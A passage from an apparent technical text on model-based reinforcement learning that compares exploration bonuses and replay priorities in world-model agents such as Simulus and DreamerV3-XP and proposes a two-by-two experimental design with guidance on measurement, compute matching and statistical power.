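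The trust at each step of a rollout is also multiplied by the trust at earlier steps, so a distant reward counts for less when the predicted path to it is uncertain. Ten steps with a trust of 0.9 each leave a combined trust of about 0.35. In a navigation test, an agent that also abandoned its plan when trust fell sharply reached the goal in 190 steps, compared with 362 for the ordinary agent.

This method discards nothing, but it relies on the critic being more accurate than the rollout. That may not be true in unfamiliar states, because Dreamer's critic learned most of its values from the same model.

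## Testing whether dividing exploration helps

An agent can earn a bonus for collecting new experience and also use a replay priority to train its model on that experience more often. To find out whether combining them is worthwhile, a designer has to compare four agents: one with both, one with neither, one with only the bonus, and one with only the priority.

### Simulus

In *M3*, Cohen, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced an agent they later renamed Simulus. Like IRIS, it turns observations into tokens, predicts the next ones, and trains its policy entirely in imagination. On Atari, it differs from its predecessor, REM, mainly by adding an exploration bonus, a replay priority, and a method of predicting rewards and values as probabilities over bins, similar to DreamerV3's.

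The bonus comes from four small predictors on top of the world model. Each trains on a different quarter of every batch, and a stop-gradient keeps their losses from changing the rest of the model. They predict probabilities, so Cohen and colleagues measure disagreement with the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*:

$$\delta = \text{H}\Big(\frac{1}{4}\sum_i p_i\Big) - \frac{1}{4}\sum_i \text{H}(p_i)$$

Here $p_i$ is one predictor's forecast and H is entropy. If all four predictors give a television pixel an even chance of being black or white, both terms are ln 2 and the bonus is zero. If two predictors give probability 1 to the south corridor continuing and the other two give it probability 0, the first term is ln 2 and the second is zero, so the bonus is ln 2, or about 0.69. The policy trains on a weighted sum of this bonus and the predicted task reward.

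To train the world model, Simulus draws 70% of each batch of stored sequences uniformly and 30% with probability proportional to $e^{\text{loss}}$. A sequence whose loss is 3 higher than another's is about 20 times as likely to be drawn for the prioritised 30%. The policy's imagined rollouts start from uniformly drawn sequences, so, unlike in Curious Replay, prioritising sequences for the world model doesn't change which sequences the policy trains from.

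Cohen and colleagues trained Simulus five times on each task. On the 26 games of Atari 100k, with a human player's score as 1, the results were:

| Agent | Mean | Median | Mean of the middle half | Games above human level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulus | 1.645 | 0.982 | 0.990 | 13 |
| REM | 1.222 | 0.280 | 0.673 | 12 |
| DreamerV3 | 1.124 | 0.485 | 0.487 | 9 |

Simulus did slightly better on average than DreamerV3 on control tasks with sensor readings. In Craftax, with 1 million steps, it beat another world-model agent and several model-free agents, including two with exploration bonuses.

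The gains on Atari did not come from the games that are hardest to explore. Simulus scored 100 in *Private Eye* and 258 in *Frostbite*, compared with 882 and 909 for DreamerV3. It did well in *Freeway*, but so did REM, which has no bonus. The researchers made both agents choose actions less randomly in that game, which helps them keep moving towards the first reward.

Cohen and colleagues removed each of the three additions in turn and tested the agent on eight Atari games and eight control tasks. All three contributed, and the bonus was especially important on both benchmarks. The bonus's importance is notable given such short training, because steps the agent uses to reduce the model's uncertainty cannot be used to pursue the task.

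The experiment probably overstates the effects on Atari, because Cohen and colleagues chose games where performance varied a lot. Simulus beat REM on all eight of those games but scored lower on four of the other 18. The experiment also can't confirm their conclusion that the additions strengthen one another, though it is plausible, because they never removed the bonus and the replay priority together.

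### DreamerV3-XP

*DreamerV3-XP* adds a bonus and a replay priority to DreamerV3. Several forward models predict future latent states, and a shared reward predictor estimates the reward in each. The bonus is the mean of these estimates plus their variance, averaged over the rollout.

This exploration bonus is unusual because it includes the mean. If half the models lead to a predicted reward of 1 and half to 0, the bonus for that step is 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. If all of them lead to a reward of 1, the bonus is 1. The agent therefore gets a larger bonus for a certain reward than for an uncertain one. Any improvement could also come from averaging several models' reward estimates, as most of LOVE's lead seemed to.

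The replay priority of a stored trajectory is

$$s = (\lambda_r + \lambda_\delta\,\delta)\,R + \lambda_\epsilon\,\epsilon$$

where R is the trajectory's return, δ the critic's error, ε the error in reconstructing its images, and each λ a weight. The formula multiplies the critic's error by the return, so that error has no effect on a trajectory without reward. If the delivery robot explores the south corridor but doesn't reach the dock, only the image error can raise that trip's priority.

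The tests covered three Atari games and two control tasks with image input, with two training runs per setting and sometimes only one. The bonus slightly sped up learning in *Krull*. On a task that involves catching a ball in a cup, it helped a little when its weight changed during training, and one of those runs learned much faster than the others. The replay priority lowered the dynamics loss on all five tasks and made return rise earlier in *Krull*.

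However, these are training losses, and the two agents trained on different selections of data. The lower loss could mean that the model predicts the environment better, or that it memorised a smaller set of trajectories by training on them more often. Distinguishing these explanations would require testing both models on recordings that neither has trained on.

### The comparison missing from each study

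*DreamerV3-XP* tests each addition separately and reports no agent with both. Together, the two studies cover every combination, but neither covers all four:

| Bonus | Replay priority | Simulus | *DreamerV3-XP* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | Missing | Tested |
| On | Off | Tested | Tested |
| Off | On | Tested | Tested |
| On | On | Tested | Missing |

Results from one study can't replace the results missing from the other, because the agents, bonuses and tasks all differ. REM can't stand in for the missing Simulus agent either, because it also lacks the new method of predicting rewards and values.

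*RIWANav* (2026), a navigation study, has a similar limitation. It compares ways of updating a world model while a policy learns to find its way through a city. Training the model on recorded expert actions lowered the success rate by 2.08 points compared with leaving the model frozen. Replacing those actions with similar ones proposed by the improved policy then raised it by 6.60 points, and giving priority to novel and badly predicted examples added another 3.42, for a total gain of 7.94 points over the frozen model. Because each change was made on top of the previous one, the results don't show what the priority would have achieved with the expert's actions.

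There is better evidence that the effects depend on the environment. Ferrao and Cunha's bonus helped DreamerV3 in Crafter but hurt it in Minigrid. In Kauvar and colleagues' experiments, a replay priority helped both with Plan2Explore's bonus and without any bonus, but on different tasks, so the two effects can't be compared. Whether the effects of a bonus and a replay priority add up, overlap or strengthen each other is therefore still unknown.

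### A two-by-two test

The direct way to answer it is to train all four agents on the same task. Let $Y_{00}$ be the average result with neither addition, $Y_{10}$ with the bonus only, $Y_{01}$ with the replay priority only, and $Y_{11}$ with both. The *interaction* is the bonus's effect with the priority on, minus its effect with the priority off:

$$I = (Y_{11} - Y_{01}) - (Y_{10} - Y_{00}) = Y_{11} - Y_{10} - Y_{01} + Y_{00}$$

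If higher results are better, zero means the combined gain equals the sum of the separate gains, a positive number means the additions strengthen each other, and a negative number usually means they overlap.

All four agents need the same number of environment steps, including any spent exploring without a task. Each network also needs the same number of gradient updates and the same batch size across agents. Lu and colleagues calculate 25,000 updates for DreamerV3's world model on Atari 100k. When they matched the number of updates in STORM's offline training to its usual schedule, the offline batches were larger, so the model still saw more data.

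Two further precautions keep the comparison clean:

- Train the ensemble in all four agents, and set the weight of the bonus to zero where the bonus is off. The amount of computation then stays nearly the same.
- Start every policy's imagined rollouts from uniformly drawn states, as Simulus does. Otherwise, turning on the replay priority also changes the policy's practice.

The same design can test a separate exploring policy. "Bonus on" then means that this policy collects a fixed share of the steps, and the task policy collects that many fewer.

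### What to measure

To test the world model, the designer should use a mixture of policies to record test trajectories that no agent trains on, then group the states in them by how often the agent with neither addition visited them. The groups must be the same for all four agents, because if each agent's own visit counts defined its groups, the averages would cover different states for different agents. The multi-step error described earlier, over 1, 5 and 15 steps, is a suitable measure.

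The policy is evaluated by its task return in the real environment, excluding the bonus. Recording the whole learning curve helps because an added component can speed up learning without improving the final score.

Two tests are useful for checking whether the model can be reused. In the first, the designer changes the reward, for example by moving the loading dock, and trains a new policy in the frozen model. In the second, the environment changes, for example when a corridor closes, and the designer counts the steps the agent needs to recover.

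Keller and colleagues used a test of the first kind with a simulated walking robot. Their agents explored in a standing task, and new policies then had to make the robot stand, walk or run. They also trained an agent on the standing task itself, to test whether free exploration gives a more reusable model than experience collected for one task.

When agents adapt with new data, the best exploration method can depend on whether we measure the score after a fixed number of steps or the number of steps saved. When Keller and colleagues' robot adapted from standing to running using sensor readings, RND gave the highest score after a fixed number of steps, but prediction error in learned features saved the most steps. Every agent's new policy also has to get the same amount of training in the frozen model, because Keller and colleagues found that more of this training could make later adaptation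 worse.

### Reading an interaction

The following table uses invented numbers for the delivery robot. Model error is the percentage of 15-step predictions that end in the wrong place, and scores run from 0 to 100. The last column shows how many thousand steps the robot needs to recover after a corridor closes.

| Invented results: bonus / replay priority | Error, familiar places | Error, rarely visited places | Task score | Score after the dock moves | Steps to recover |
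|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off / off | 2 | 40 | 60 | 30 | 90 |
| On / off | 3 | 28 | 66 | 55 | 60 |
| Off / on | 3 | 34 | 64 | 45 | 50 |
| On / on | 3 | 12 | 80 | 58 | 20 |
| Interaction | −1 | −10 | +10 | −12 | 0 |

On the task score, the bonus alone adds 6 points and the priority alone adds 4. If these gains added up, the agent with both would score 70. It scores 80, so the interaction is +10. Judging by the model's error in rarely visited places, the likely reason is that the bonus brings back records from the far end of the south corridor and the priority makes the model train on them often. Lower error is better, so an interaction of −10 on this measure also means that the bonus and the priority strengthen each other.

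After the dock moves, the gains overlap, with 25 and 15 points separately but only 28 together. In recovery from a closed corridor, the savings add up exactly, with 30,000 and 40,000 steps separately and 70,000 together. A single agent can therefore show all three patterns, depending on the measure.

The table also shows how the two studies' designs could lead to different conclusions about the same agents. In a test like the one for Simulus, the full agent would lose 16 points without the bonus and 14 without the priority. These losses add up to 30, although the full agent leads the basic one by only 20. In a test like the one in *DreamerV3-XP*, adding the bonus alone would gain 6 points and adding the priority alone would gain 4. These gains add up to 10, which would make the combination look half as valuable as it is.

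### Crediting exploration for extra computation

A larger ensemble, more updates or a different network can raise an agent's score even if its exploration is no better. On the same type of graphics card, Lu and colleagues needed 23 to 25 hours to train Simulus on one Atari game, but 4 to 4.5 hours to train DreamerV3. The two agents also have different kinds of world model. Simulus's lead over DreamerV3 is therefore weak evidence that its bonus helps. Tests that remove the bonus from Simulus provide much stronger evidence. Where training time matters, a designer should also compare agents after equal computing time.

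### Judging the model on its own policy's data

An exploring agent visits places that are harder to predict, so its model can look worse on its own data even when it is better. Suppose rarely visited places make up 1% of the data from the robot with neither addition and 30% of the data from the robot with both. With the invented errors above, the first robot's model has an average error of 2.4% on its own data, and the second's has 5.7%. In rarely visited places, though, the second model's error is less than a third of the first's.

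As in Pong, a policy can score well even when the world model is weak. In *Kangaroo*, Simulus scored 6,656 and REM scored 468, one of Simulus's largest gains. When Lu and colleagues trained their own copy of Simulus on this game, it scored 8,220, but a new policy trained in its frozen model scored 0. The bonus and the replay priority had not produced a model in which a policy could be trained from scratch.

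### Too few training runs

Training the same agent again can give a very different score. Simulus's published average in *Up N Down*, one of the eight games in the removal tests, was 10,417 over five runs. Lu and colleagues' single run scored 4,384, although differences in how the two groups evaluated the agent may explain part of the gap. Testing one trained agent on 20 or 100 episodes measures that agent precisely but doesn't show how much scores vary between training runs.

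Interactions need more runs than simple effects because they combine the uncertainty of four averages. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of s, and each of the four agents has n runs, the standard error of the interaction is

$$\frac{2s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

With s = 10 and five runs per agent, the interaction's standard error is 8.9, so the invented interaction of +10 could easily be chance. With 16 runs per agent, the standard error falls to 5, and the same interaction is twice its standard error. The bonus's average effect, over agents with and without the replay priority, has half the interaction's standard error. In the example, that effect is 11 points with a standard error of 4.5 after five runs, so it would be fairly clear after far fewer runs than the interaction would.

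### Tuning the bonus for each task

Cohen and colleagues weighted the bonus and the task reward equally on Atari, the bonus ten times as heavily as the task reward on the control tasks, and the task reward 100 times as heavily as the bonus in Craftax. The relative weight of the bonus therefore varied by a factor of 1,000. They explain that rewards differ greatly in size and frequency, with typical control scores around 1,000 and Craftax scores rarely above 20. The adjustment is reasonable, and they didn't tune the weight for every task separately, but the results don't show that one setting would work on a new benchmark.

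Reporting the same runs that were used to choose the best weight also exaggerates the gain. Suppose the bonus has no effect, and a designer tries five weights with five runs each. With the same standard deviation of 10, the best weight will on average appear to improve the score by about 5 points. The designer can avoid this by choosing the weight on separate tasks, or by retraining the chosen agent with new random seeds and reporting only those runs. The agents without a bonus should get the same amount of tuning.
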